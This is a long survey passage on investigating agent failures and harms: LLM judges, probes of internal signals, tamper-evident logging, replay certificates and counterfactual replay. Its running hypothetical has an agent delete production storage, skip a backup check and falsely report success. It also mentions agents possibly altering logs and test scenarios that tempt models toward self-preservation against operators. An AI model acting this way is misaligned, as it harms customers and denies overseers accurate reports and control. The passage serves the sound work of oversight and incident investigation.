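A judge that only reads the transcript cannot check whether it is accurate. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a judge called AutoTriage that can also run code, repeat tests and examine error logs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software environment. When a coding agent fails a benchmark task, AutoTriage determines whether the agent was at fault or the task itself was defective, for example because its instructions were ambiguous or its tests unreliable. This is a broader question than the one the judges in Who&When answer.

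The measure of success is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.929 with one another, and the best version of AutoTriage, which used GPT-5.2 Codex, reached 0.833. With only two equally common answers, these values would mean agreement in about 96% and 92% of cases.

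This is much better than any judge's step accuracy on natural failures, but the two shouldn't be compared directly, because choosing between a few kinds of fault is easier than choosing one step out of fifty. Access to the sandbox also helped some models more than others.

The errors were systematic. Weaker models blamed the task too often and argued plausibly in the agent's defence instead of looking for the cause. In an investigation, this would shift suspicion from the agent to the person who wrote the instructions. The GPT-6 models in Shen and colleagues' study tended to find mistakes even in successful runs, so an investigator should measure a judge's bias before relying on that judge. The test runs need known answers and should include some in which the agent did nothing wrong.

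Some runs are too long for a model to read all at once. *SAFARI* gives the judge tools for searching the transcript and opening selected parts of it. Because the judge reads only the parts it chooses to open, it can miss the responsible step.

### Tracing how steps depend on one another

Many wrong answers come from confusing the source of an error with its consequences. Several methods therefore make the judge work out which earlier results each step used before it names the responsible step.

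In *DeFA*, a language model first writes rules for linking steps that belong together, such as a request to a tool and the tool's reply, and an ordinary program applies these rules to the transcript. The model then adds links wherever a later step uses a value, conclusion or instruction from an earlier one. If the run is long, the method divides it into segments, and the model reads one segment in full with summaries of the others.

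Next, the model lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements. It traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and notes whether later steps relied on the error, made it worse or corrected it. Finally, the model compares the candidates. For each plausible one, it judges whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether that would have prevented the failure.

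One example is a question about how many films appear in two top-ten lists. An agent retrieves a table at step 12, and another agent compares the lists at step 16. At step 19 the system answers five, but the correct answer is six. The table from step 12 is correct and has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the comparison at step 16 leaves it out and counts the film just below it instead. *DeFA* identifies step 16 as the responsible step, which matches the experts' label.

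In the deleted-volume case, the same procedure would link the report to the deletion, the deletion to the plan, and the plan to the misreading at step 2, which it would probably identify as the responsible step. *DeFA* can also flag that a necessary operation, such as the backup check, is missing, but it still has to attach this finding to a recorded step.

With GLM-5.2, the method found the labelled step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs, compared with 43.5% for the best competing method on the same model. When the researchers removed the links between steps from the final comparison but kept the same candidates and evidence, accuracy fell to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83% of runs, so the method's main weakness is choosing between them. For runs of 33 steps or more, accuracy was only 17.2%.

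*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has the model write an expectation of how the task should go. The model is given the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. This is a sensible precaution, since the later steps in a run can be consistent with an early mistake. The expectation also lists likely risks, including skipped checks, which gives the judge some chance of noticing an omission.

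The model then labels how pairs of suspicious steps are related. For example, the later step may build on the earlier one, correct it, or introduce a new error. If a step only builds on a result that was already wrong, the search moves back to the source of that result. If a later step corrected an error, the model drops the earlier step unless its effects continued by another route. The model then examines the three strongest remaining candidates and picks one. Finally, it compares its choice with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each, to guard against sticking with its first plausible answer.

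The best versions found the labelled step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones, compared with 37.3% and 20.7% for *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on artificially corrupted and replayed runs. On the long runs, answers fell within five steps of the label 43% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong judgement at an early stage can affect all the later ones and that their method may miss links between distant steps.

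Like AgentLocate, neither method reruns the agent, so it is only a prediction that correcting step 16 would have rescued the run. That prediction may be very safe when only one addition remains, as in the film example, but it is much less safe when forty decisions remain.

Such a prediction can be good enough for a developer. When a program that rewrites an agent's written guidance used *DeFA*'s diagnoses instead of its own failure analysis, the agent's accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher. The guidance drew on many runs, so a few wrong diagnoses probably did little damage, but someone investigating a single incident has no other runs to offset a wrong diagnosis.

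### Reading a model's internal signals

A language model computes many internal values as it reads, and only a small part of this information reaches its written answer. Some methods use these values directly, usually from an open-weight model, where anyone can inspect them. This model can be different from the one that ran the agent.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MASPrism*, begin with surprise. For each token, it is

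−log *P*(token | everything before it)

so a token that the model considered unlikely gets a high value. Averaged over a step, surprise tends to be high where a failure becomes visible, for instance in an error message. The original mistake often looks ordinary. In the long Who&When runs that they could analyse in full, the labelled step was among the five most surprising steps only 27% of the time.

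The method then uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Liu and colleagues took the five most surprising steps and ranked earlier steps by how much attention they received from those five. The labelled step was now among the top five in 65% of the same runs. The complete method put the labelled step first in 27.6% of the long runs and took under three seconds per run with a very small model. However, when Jin and colleagues tested *MASPrism* for comparison, it found only 3 of 58 labelled steps, compared with the equivalent of 16 of 58 in the original result. I would not rely on the higher figure until someone explains the difference.

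On *Who&When Pro*, *MASPrism* found 11% of the planted errors, which is worse than random guessing. Planted errors therefore don't seem to be detectable just by looking for surprising text, even if a trained classifier can recognise them.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem termed downstream contamination. In one example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It then makes several failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the original click. A method that scores each step separately will tend to choose one of these attempts as the responsible step.

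Their method, SOAP, first gives every step a score *S* for how little it resembles the ordinary steps in a collection of failed runs. It then passes part of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

new score of step *i* = *S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ

*B*ᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each attends to step *i*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose in a shortened version of the deleted-volume case the misreading scores 2, the deletion 3 and the final report 0.5. If only the deletion draws on the misreading, only the report draws on the deletion, and γ is 1, the misreading's score rises to 5 and the deletion's to 3.5, so the method identifies the misreading as the responsible step.

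With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the long ones. It needs no step labels for training, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose γ and other settings. An investigator with a new kind of agent would also need some labelled runs to choose these settings.

*ReCast*, the classifier from Jin and colleagues that did so well on planted errors, averages a model's internal values over each step. It compares these averages with the average for successful runs and passes the results to a small network that ranks the steps. The network learns from runs with labelled steps, so it also learns any biases in how people or programs labelled them.

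Zheng and colleagues investigated why models do so poorly when asked directly to find the responsible step. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values at the end of each step and selects the step with the highest sum. For a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, the best prompting protocol found the labelled step in 14% of the short runs and 7% of the long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. Results were similar for the six other small models they tested.

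The paper calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning that the model's internal values contain information about the failing step that its written answer doesn't reflect. But the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the prompted model had no such examples. The probe may have learned patterns in the labels, such as a tendency to blame certain agents or early steps. A second probe given only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the gap these patterns explain.

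Zheng and colleagues also tried to bring the written answer closer to the internal information. Attention in these models is divided among units called heads. The researchers used labelled runs to find the heads that most often attended to the labelled step. In a new run, they select a step by a vote among these heads, then adjust other heads, which strongly influence the written answer, to favour that step's number. This procedure, called grafting, raised the same Qwen model's accuracy to 30% on short runs and 11% on long ones. It was more accurate than direct prompting in most settings but usually less accurate than the probe.

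The table compares step accuracy on Who&When, in percent, for methods with separate results for short and long runs. The last row is the probe that did best on long runs among the Qwen models.

| Method and model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna (Jin and colleagues) | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4 | 35.7 |
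| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0 | 25.9 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| Linear probe, Qwen 7B (Zheng and colleagues) | 47.6 | 28.6 |

Very different methods reach about 50% accuracy on short runs and 25% to 40% on long ones. The test sets are too small to show which method is best, and the strongest current models do about as well with a plain question as weaker models do with elaborate procedures. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, since experts often disagree about which step is responsible. If so, better judges would not score much higher on Who&When, and researchers would need a different kind of evidence to measure further progress.

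### Using a judge's answer after a harmful run

A judge's answer is an inference from text. Researchers have measured how often such inferences match an expert's label when an agent failed a task, and on long runs the inferences are wrong more often than right. Hardly any comparable measurements exist for agents that caused harm. Who&When, *Who&When Pro* and *LongRCA Bench* consist of failed tasks, and Shen and colleagues sorted their software repairs by whether the agent had solved the task, not whether it had caused harm.

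The error rate could be quite different for harmful runs. It might be lower if the damage is obvious, such as a deletion, because the judge only has to work backwards from it. But it might be higher if the run achieved its goal, because the transcript would contain no failing test or wrong answer to start from. A judge told to look for the mistake that made a task fail also hasn't been asked to report an action that helped the task along but exceeded the agent's authority.

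Researchers could measure this by having several people independently label a set of harmful runs, including some that met the task's own success criteria. The labels would need to distinguish the act that did the damage from earlier mistakes and skipped checks, since an investigator may need all three. The set should also include harmless runs, because the GPT-6 models tend to report mistakes where there are none.

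Until then, a judge is more useful for listing steps to examine than for choosing one. On one set of natural failures, *ReCast* had the labelled step among its first five choices 78% of the time, but its first choice was right only 36% of the time. A person can check five candidates, even in a run with hundreds of steps. But the list can omit the responsible step, so the person should also check the points where a rule required something the agent didn't do.

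A convincing explanation should not count as confirmation that the judge found the responsible step. *LongRCA Bench* warns that matching a human label does not establish that the judge's reasoning is right. In and colleagues scored the explanations, and most models received more than 7 out of 10, but another language model assigned those scores by comparing the explanations with the experts' reasons. A judge can describe a plausible route from a misread volume list to a deleted volume without any evidence that the agent would have acted differently if it had read the list correctly.

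Shen and colleagues tested whether judges' labels could help decide where to restart an agent. Restarting at points chosen from measured success rates raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the judges' labels lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The runs were software repairs, which could be restored exactly and run again. A real incident can be checked this way only if somebody recorded enough of the run to restore it.

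## Recording a run so that it can be restored

To test whether a step mattered, an investigator has to return the agent to the state it was in just before that step. A transcript shows what the agent wrote, but the agent's next action also depended on its settings, its tools and the state of the machines it was working on. Somebody has to save most of this during the run, because it is usually gone afterwards.

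### What the record should hold

The table lists what a usable record contains, with the deleted volume as the example.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts and history at each step | The agent decided from this text, and even a small change to it can lead to a different decision. |
| Model version and sampling settings | Together they fix the policy, and so the chance of misreading the volume list. |
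| Tool calls and their results | They show whether the list was wrong or the agent misread it. |
| Environment state (files, databases, running programs) | The agent can only decide about the volume again if a copy of it exists. |
| Random streams | Software around the agent may also draw random numbers, for instance to time a retry. |
| Clocks | A backup that was recent during the run may look out of date a week later. |
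| Permissions | They show why an agent on a test job could delete production storage. |
| Human approvals | They show who agreed to what, and what that person could see at the time. |
| Summaries that replaced earlier context | After such a replacement, the agent no longer sees the original text. |

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the scaffolding often replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Suppose the agent read the runbook early on and the summary left out the rule about backups. If the record kept only the full conversation, the skipped check would look careless, even though the agent could no longer see the rule. An investigator needs both the summary and the text it replaced.

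### What tracing standards capture

Many companies record what their software does using conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers each model call and tool use. The conventions include fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and the seed (a number that sets the starting point for random choices).

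Recording prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results is optional and off by default because this data is often large and sensitive. A company that kept the defaults would know that its agent had called a deletion tool, but not which volume the agent had named.

The longer field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no fields for the state of the environment, the position of random streams, permissions, human approvals or compaction. If a company records the input messages, a compaction summary will appear among them, but no dedicated field marks it as a summary. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, which may add some of the missing fields. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, the new version covers memory operations and is still marked as in development.

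### What fuller traces add

Fuller records help investigators even if they never rerun the system. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, using a benchmark called TraceElephant. They ran three agent systems on research questions, web tasks and software repairs, and kept the 220 runs that failed. For every step, they recorded the full input that the model received, its output and any available tool logs. They also kept the agents' configuration, the system's code and a working copy of the system for reruns.

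Who&When contains only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from that text alone. In the deleted-volume case, such a record would show the agent calling the volume a test volume, but it might not include the list the agent had read.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by hiding parts of the record from a judge that could search the trace and had the correct answer to each task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge named the labelled agent or step.

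| What the judge could read | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66 | 30 |
| Without task and system information | 57 | 23 |
| Without the input to each step | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |

The paper's 76% gain in step accuracy is a relative increase, from 17% to 30%. More of that gain came from the inputs than from the system information. Even with everything available, the judge was wrong about the step in seven out of ten runs.

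A version that could also rerun the system from a suspected step did slightly better, at 33%, but six more correct answers in 220 runs are too few to show that rerunning helps. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method followed the run for only three more steps after changing a step's input, so it was also a weak test of what can be done with a restorable record.

The labels follow a different rule from those in Who&When. Chen and colleagues label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, and if a later step was supposed to catch a mistake, they label the step that failed to catch it. In the deleted-volume case, that step would probably be the skipped check, not the misreading. Jin and colleagues report that two of the three systems, which produced most of the runs, averaged about 25 steps per run and never exceeded 59. It is not known how much a fuller trace helps in runs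 of several hundred steps or in runs that ended in harm.

### Why a faithful restart is hard

The simplest way to recreate a run is to restart the agent on the same task, but this often produces a different failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using one model at temperature zero. When they restarted a run from the beginning, the same failure recurred in 68% of attempts.

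One method replays the recorded opening of the run. It restarts the agents, intercepts every call to a model or tool, and checks the call against the record. It returns the recorded answer if the two match and stops if they don't. At the chosen step, it lets the agents continue live. This reproduced the failure in 81% of attempts. In most cases, the chosen step came so early that only two or three recorded events could be reused, and the gain over a full restart was about 10 percentage points. When nine or more events could be reused, the gain was 26 points. These rates are approximate because a language model judged whether two failures were the same.

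The replayed openings matched the record every time, and the remaining differences arose mainly after the agents began running live. The model is one source of variation. Shah observed that a model on a machine serving a single user can repeat itself exactly if the seed is fixed, but hosted models generally can't be relied on to do so. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of the four calls they compared returned the same output, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

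Providers also withdraw old models. An outside investigator can then still replay the recorded answers, but can't measure how often the same model would have skipped the backup check. Testing a newer model would only show how often that model skips it. An open-weight model avoids this problem if somebody kept the exact version.

Outside services change too. In one run that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia's interface had responded normally in the original run but rejected the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

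Replaying recorded responses works only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. Suppose an investigator restores the agent to step 4 of the deleted-volume case, and this time it carries out the backup check. The record contains no response to that check because the original agent never made it, so the investigator needs a working copy of the backup system as it was that day. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes a related distinction between things software can recompute, things it can save a copy of, and things nobody captured, which no replay can recover.

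Some actions can't be undone. A deleted volume can't be recovered unless somebody copied it beforehand, and a restored agent with real credentials could delete another one. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. That makes reruns safe, but the simulation has to behave like the original system in every respect that affected the agent.

### Snapshots that agree with one another and are still wrong

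A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment at one moment. Engineers usually check that a restored snapshot is intact by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether matching hashes are enough.

The researchers used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, and chose 24 states partway through its tasks. A fixed program that knew the correct answers, not a language model, made the calls and retried those that failed. From each state, the researchers let the original run continue, restored five copies from a snapshot of that state, and compared what happened.

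| Comparison | States that differed, 5% of calls failing | States that differed, 20% of calls failing |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot plus position of the random stream, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

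The random failures came from a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers for each seed. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of its sequence. The snapshot didn't store how much, so every restored copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. The five copies therefore agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers.

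The final grade never differed in any condition, because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded. Someone comparing only the grades would have concluded that the snapshots worked perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how a language model would have reacted to the different tool failures, but an agent that receives an unexpected error may well change its plan. In the deleted-volume case, the agent might have tried the backup check and given up when the tool timed out. If the tool worked in the restored run, the investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had no reason to skip the check.

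A restoration can also fail without producing an error. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using the versions in its memory. Only a separate check of the data revealed the problem.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose that anyone who draws conclusions from a restored run should first report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing is changed. In their experiment, the plain snapshot's rate would have been 15 out of 24 (63%) at the lower failure rate and 4 out of 24 (17%) at the higher one. They reviewed several methods that rerun agents, including Shah's and the one behind *Who&When Pro*, and found none that reports such a rate.

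The certificate can take two forms. Exact replay means that the restored run repeats the reference run in every detail, with the same random numbers. An investigator needs it for a claim about one particular course of events. Agreement in distribution is weaker. It means that restored and reference runs produce each outcome about equally often:

|*p*(restored) − *p*(reference)| ≤ *m*

Here *p* is the rate of some outcome, such as deleting the volume, and *m* is a margin fixed before the test. This is enough to support a claim about the chance of harm, and it may be the only form available with hosted models.

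If both rates are near 50%, estimating the difference between them to within five percentage points requires roughly 770 runs on each side. A real incident leaves only one original run to compare with, so an investigator would probably have to certify the restoration method on staged runs of the same system, then assume it worked equally well for the incident.

A certificate should also specify what was compared. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents several times on invented financial cases. One agent reached the same decision every time in 84% of the cases but used its tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a faulty record, but only the first called the tool that alerts a human. Someone investigating a harmful run would want to know about that difference, and comparing only the final decisions would not reveal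 it.

### Who holds the record and whether to trust it

Several organisations usually hold parts of the record. The business that used the agent may have the tool logs, the model's provider knows which version ran, and a cloud company may have its own log of deleted files. Any of them may later be held responsible for the harm, so an investigator shouldn't rely on one party's records. If the agent's log omits a deletion, the cloud company's log should still show it.

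Hashes can also help detect tampering. A common method is to hash each log entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so someone outside the company needs a copy of the latest hash from soon after the run. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes sealed records of this general kind, from which an investigator can reconstruct a run without calling a live model. The agent should have no write access to the log, since it might otherwise alter the evidence of its actions.

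A seal shows only that nobody changed the record after it was made. Hashes of Khatchadourian's logs would have matched even though the logs had two faults. The logs gave a temperature of zero for two Anthropic models, although the software had never sent that setting. The software also rewrote the logs for cases in which the decision varied between runs, leaving the tool outputs empty where they were most needed.

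Privacy limits what companies can keep, because a complete record contains whatever the agent read, including customers' data and passwords. For systems in real use, OpenTelemetry suggests storing sensitive content separately, under its own access controls. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing whether an agent still works after a change, removes sensitive values before saving anything but keeps the record's structure.

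Replacing sensitive text with placeholders works for testing but can ruin an investigation. If a tool replaced two volume names with the same placeholder, nobody could later tell whether the names were easy to confuse, and a restored agent would read a different list from the one the original agent read. Encrypting the full record and restricting who can open it preserves the evidence, but the company then holds sensitive data for longer. Harm may also come to light only after the company has deleted its logs, even where the law sets a minimum period for keeping them. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for a limited time and suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports harm.

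## Counterfactual replay: redoing one step and running on

If enough of a run was recorded to restore it, an investigator can test by experiment whether a suspected step led to the harm. Researchers call this counterfactual replay. The investigator restores the run to its recorded state just before step *k* and changes one thing at that step. The investigator can let the same agent decide again or choose a different action for it, and the agent then continues to the end. Because the agent's decisions are partly random, the investigator repeats the continuation many times and compares how often the harm occurs with and without the change.

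The same idea works on units smaller than a step. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resample single sentences of a model's reasoning to measure their effect on what comes later, because one sample of reasoning isn't enough to show what influenced the model. In test scenarios built to tempt a model into acting against its operators, sentences about self-preservation had only a small causal effect, though someone reading the transcript might well have quoted them as the motive.

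### Five ways to change a step

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, writes a run as

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

where *s*₀ is the starting state, each *a* is an action, each *o* is the tool's reply, and *y* is a score for the outcome. The user supplies the function that computes *y*, so it can measure harm as easily as task failure. For the deleted volume, *y* could be 1 if customer data are lost and 0 if not.

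The method uses the do(·) notation from the study of causality. P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the chance of outcome *y* when somebody sets *x* deliberately, which can differ from the chance of *y* among runs where *x* happened by itself. For example, agents might run the backup check mostly when the ticket is clear, and a clear ticket would also make a misreading less likely.

Shah defines five operations. After each one, the agent makes all later decisions afresh.

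| Operation | What changes at step *k* | A use in the deleted-volume case |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The same model decides again | How often does this agent skip the check? |
| do_action | The investigator sets the action | Would a backup check have saved the data? |
| do_observation | The investigator replaces the tool's reply | Would clearer volume names have helped? |
| do_context | The investigator edits the history | Did it matter that a summary had dropped the backup rule? |
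| do_policy | Another model takes over from this step | Would a newer model have deleted the volume? |

To look for the responsible step, Shah applies do_resample to each step in turn. With *K* reruns from one step and a share *p* of bad outcomes among them, the 95% Wilson interval for the true chance is

( *p* + *z*²/2*K* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* + *z*²/4*K*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*K*), with *z* = 1.96

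If 19 of 20 reruns end badly, for example, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. Shah uses a bootstrap interval for the difference between the reruns and the recorded run. A program draws *K* results at random from the *K* obtained, allowing repeats, and calculates the share of bad ones. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the shares.

### Why a harmless step can look responsible

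Suppose there is a new version of the agent that deleted the volume. Whenever it decides afresh, it misreads the volume list with probability 0.3, skips the backup check with probability 0.5 and goes through with the deletion with probability 0.95. The company loses its data only if all three happen.

The restart probability is the chance of harm when the agent reruns from a given step, with everything before that step kept as recorded. From step 4 it is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, because the misreading has already happened. From step 2 it is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.1425.

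| Step | Restart probability | Rise from keeping the recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the ticket | 0.1425 | 0 |
| 2. Misreads the volume list | 0.1425 | 0.3325 |
| 3. Writes the plan | 0.475 | 0 |
| 4. Skips the backup check | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 5. Deletes the volume | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6. Reports success | 1 | 0 |

The recorded run ended in harm, so the natural baseline for the chance of harm is 1. Redoing either step 1 or step 2 lowers that chance to 0.1425. Since the agent did nothing wrong at step 1, the size of the drop is not strong evidence against step 2. A restart at step 1 also gives the agent another chance to read the volume list, run the check and hold back from the deletion. Shah points out that every rerun of this kind mixes the effect of the chosen step with the effects of all the later steps that the agent redoes, so the size of the effect can't locate the cause.

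Something similar may have happened in Canale and Soulis's simulated back office. They restarted 62 failed runs without correcting anything. The agents succeeded 3.5% of the time on average when restarted at their first irreversible action, and 27.7% of the time when restarted at random steps. Many of the random steps probably came before the first irreversible action, so the agent had more decisions to redo. This explains only part of the gap, because Canale and Soulis had selected those runs for failing consistently from the first irreversible action.

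The last column of the table avoids the problem by subtracting each restart probability from the next one. This difference is the harm version of the loss that Shen and colleagues compute for failed tasks. Step 1 now scores zero, and the skipped check scores higher than the misreading. The subtraction needs more data, though, because it combines two uncertain estimates. With 20 reruns from each step, an investigator would wrongly rank the misreading above the skipped check about one time in five.

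### How the budget moves the point of commitment

Shah's solution is to ignore the size of the effect and look for the point of commitment, defined as the last step whose interval for the effect excludes zero. This rules out step 1 if any later step's interval excludes zero.

In the example, the true point of commitment is step 5, because the agent would refrain from the deletion 5% of the time. An investigator can easily miss a chance this small. On average, one in 20 reruns from step 5 ends without harm. If exactly one of the 20 does, 36% of the bootstrap draws contain no harmless run, so the interval includes zero effect from redoing the step. At each budget in the next table, the bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four reruns end without harm.

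| Reruns from each step | Rule names step 4 | Rule names step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 2% |
| 50 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 26% | 74% |
| 200 | 1% | 99% |

For the same agent and the same record, an investigator who does 20 reruns, a typical number, would therefore report the skipped check, while one who does 200 would report the deletion.

The result also depends on the choice of interval. The Wilson interval for 19 harmful reruns out of 20 has an upper limit of 99%, so it excludes certainty. That is arguably the better answer, because a single harmless rerun proves that harm was not certain. With the Wilson interval, even 20 reruns would point to step 5 in 64% of investigations.

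In a long run, the agent may keep a small chance of recovering at dozens of late steps, so adding reruns can keep pushing the point of commitment towards the end. Deciding beforehand how large a reduction counts, say ten percentage points, is a sensible precaution. By that standard the answer in the example is step 4, and more reruns make that answer more certain instead of changing it.

### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

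Redrawing a decision only shows what this agent might have done differently. Suppose the volume names are so alike that the agent misreads the list every time. Restarting from step 2 then gives the same chance of harm as restarting from step 3, and the misreading appears to contribute nothing, although a correct reading would have saved the data. Detecting an error that the agent always makes requires replacing the action with a better one.

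*AgenTracer* uses such replacements to label failed runs automatically. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the whole run, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the full solution, and the system runs on from there. If the task still fails, the model moves to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled as the responsible one.

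They also made labels by damaging a step in a successful run and keeping the altered run if it then failed. Together the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. A small model trained on these labels found the labelled step in 58% of the mathematics runs set aside for testing, 36% of the general agent tasks and 19% of the coding runs.

The published procedure does not control for luck, and its search order makes this worse. In the deleted-volume case, the agent still avoids harm 86% of the time when its reading of the ticket at step 1 is replaced with an equally good one, for reasons unrelated to the ticket. A search that ends at the first good outcome would usually stop there and attribute the harm to step 1. Even if each rerun had only a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the search would stop too early 61% of the time when the real error was at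 step 10.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step of a failed run except the last, and they try three corrections for each. Their responsibility score for a step is

CRS(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if at least one correction of *s*ᵢ leads to success, and 0 otherwise

They repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) this way, but for most of them they did not run the agent on from the corrected step. Where no program could re-execute the later steps, a language model predicted the outcome.

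| Tasks | Failures repaired | How the researchers determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 173 of 330 | A model's prediction |
| Programming | 201 of 488 | Running the code against tests |
| Web research | 32 of 146 | A model's prediction |
| Medical web research | 149 of 335 | A model's prediction |

So 354 of the 555 repairs are predictions. When the researchers checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks by hand, they confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could decide, which suggests the predictions are fairly good. A bigger concern is that the model proposing the corrections could see the right answer, although the researchers had told it not to use that answer directly. Without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on 21 web research runs but rose slightly on programming tasks.

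Accepting any one of three corrections also makes it more likely that a step is flagged by luck. In the deleted-volume case, three plain redraws at step 1 would include at least one harmless run 99.7% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues report that 68% to 84% of the steps they flagged were correct, but they count a flagged step as correct if a repair there works, so the figure can include steps that weren't responsible but where a repair happened to succeed. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that criticises and rewrites the whole answer repaired 80% of the failures, so a high repair rate doesn't require finding the responsible step.

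### What a control adds

Canale and Soulis use a placebo that removes most of this luck by subtracting the agent's success rate after its original action. In the deleted-volume case, a new reading of the ticket would correctly score zero.

Among the other steps, later corrections score higher because the agent has fewer chances left to avoid the harm on its own. A correct reading at step 2 prevents all harm, but the agent would have avoided harm about half the time from there anyway, so the correction scores 47.5 percentage points. A backup check at step 4 scores 95 points, and a refusal to delete at step 5 scores 100. The score is a good guide to where a safeguard would work, but it tends to be highest for the last harmful act.

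Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. Each model chose one step and a replacement action for it. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No two models differed reliably once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to fix the same five runs.

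Some successful repairs made the agent read a document it had skipped, and others redid the faulty operation directly. On average the two kinds worked about equally well, at 41 and 47 points over the placebo. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that ignores a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund are both valid repairs, even though they are 35 steps apart.

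Five continuations per action are enough to estimate an average over 62 runs but not to judge a single run. In a run where the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43, a better email led to success five times out of five, and the original email did so once. In the same run, one model instead corrected a refund at step 42. Its correction never succeeded, while the agent's original refund led to success three times out of five. The 95% Wilson interval for three out of five is 23% to 88%. The models' choices of step were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures again, it chose the same step for 74% of them.

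### Diagnose, repair and check

Some researchers use replay to test a judge's diagnosis. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first divide a run into attempts, each with a plan and the steps that carry it out. They do this because an agent that gets stuck often makes a new plan, and each attempt can then contain its own decisive error. They reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and considered the expert label uncertain in 14, nine of which contained several attempts.

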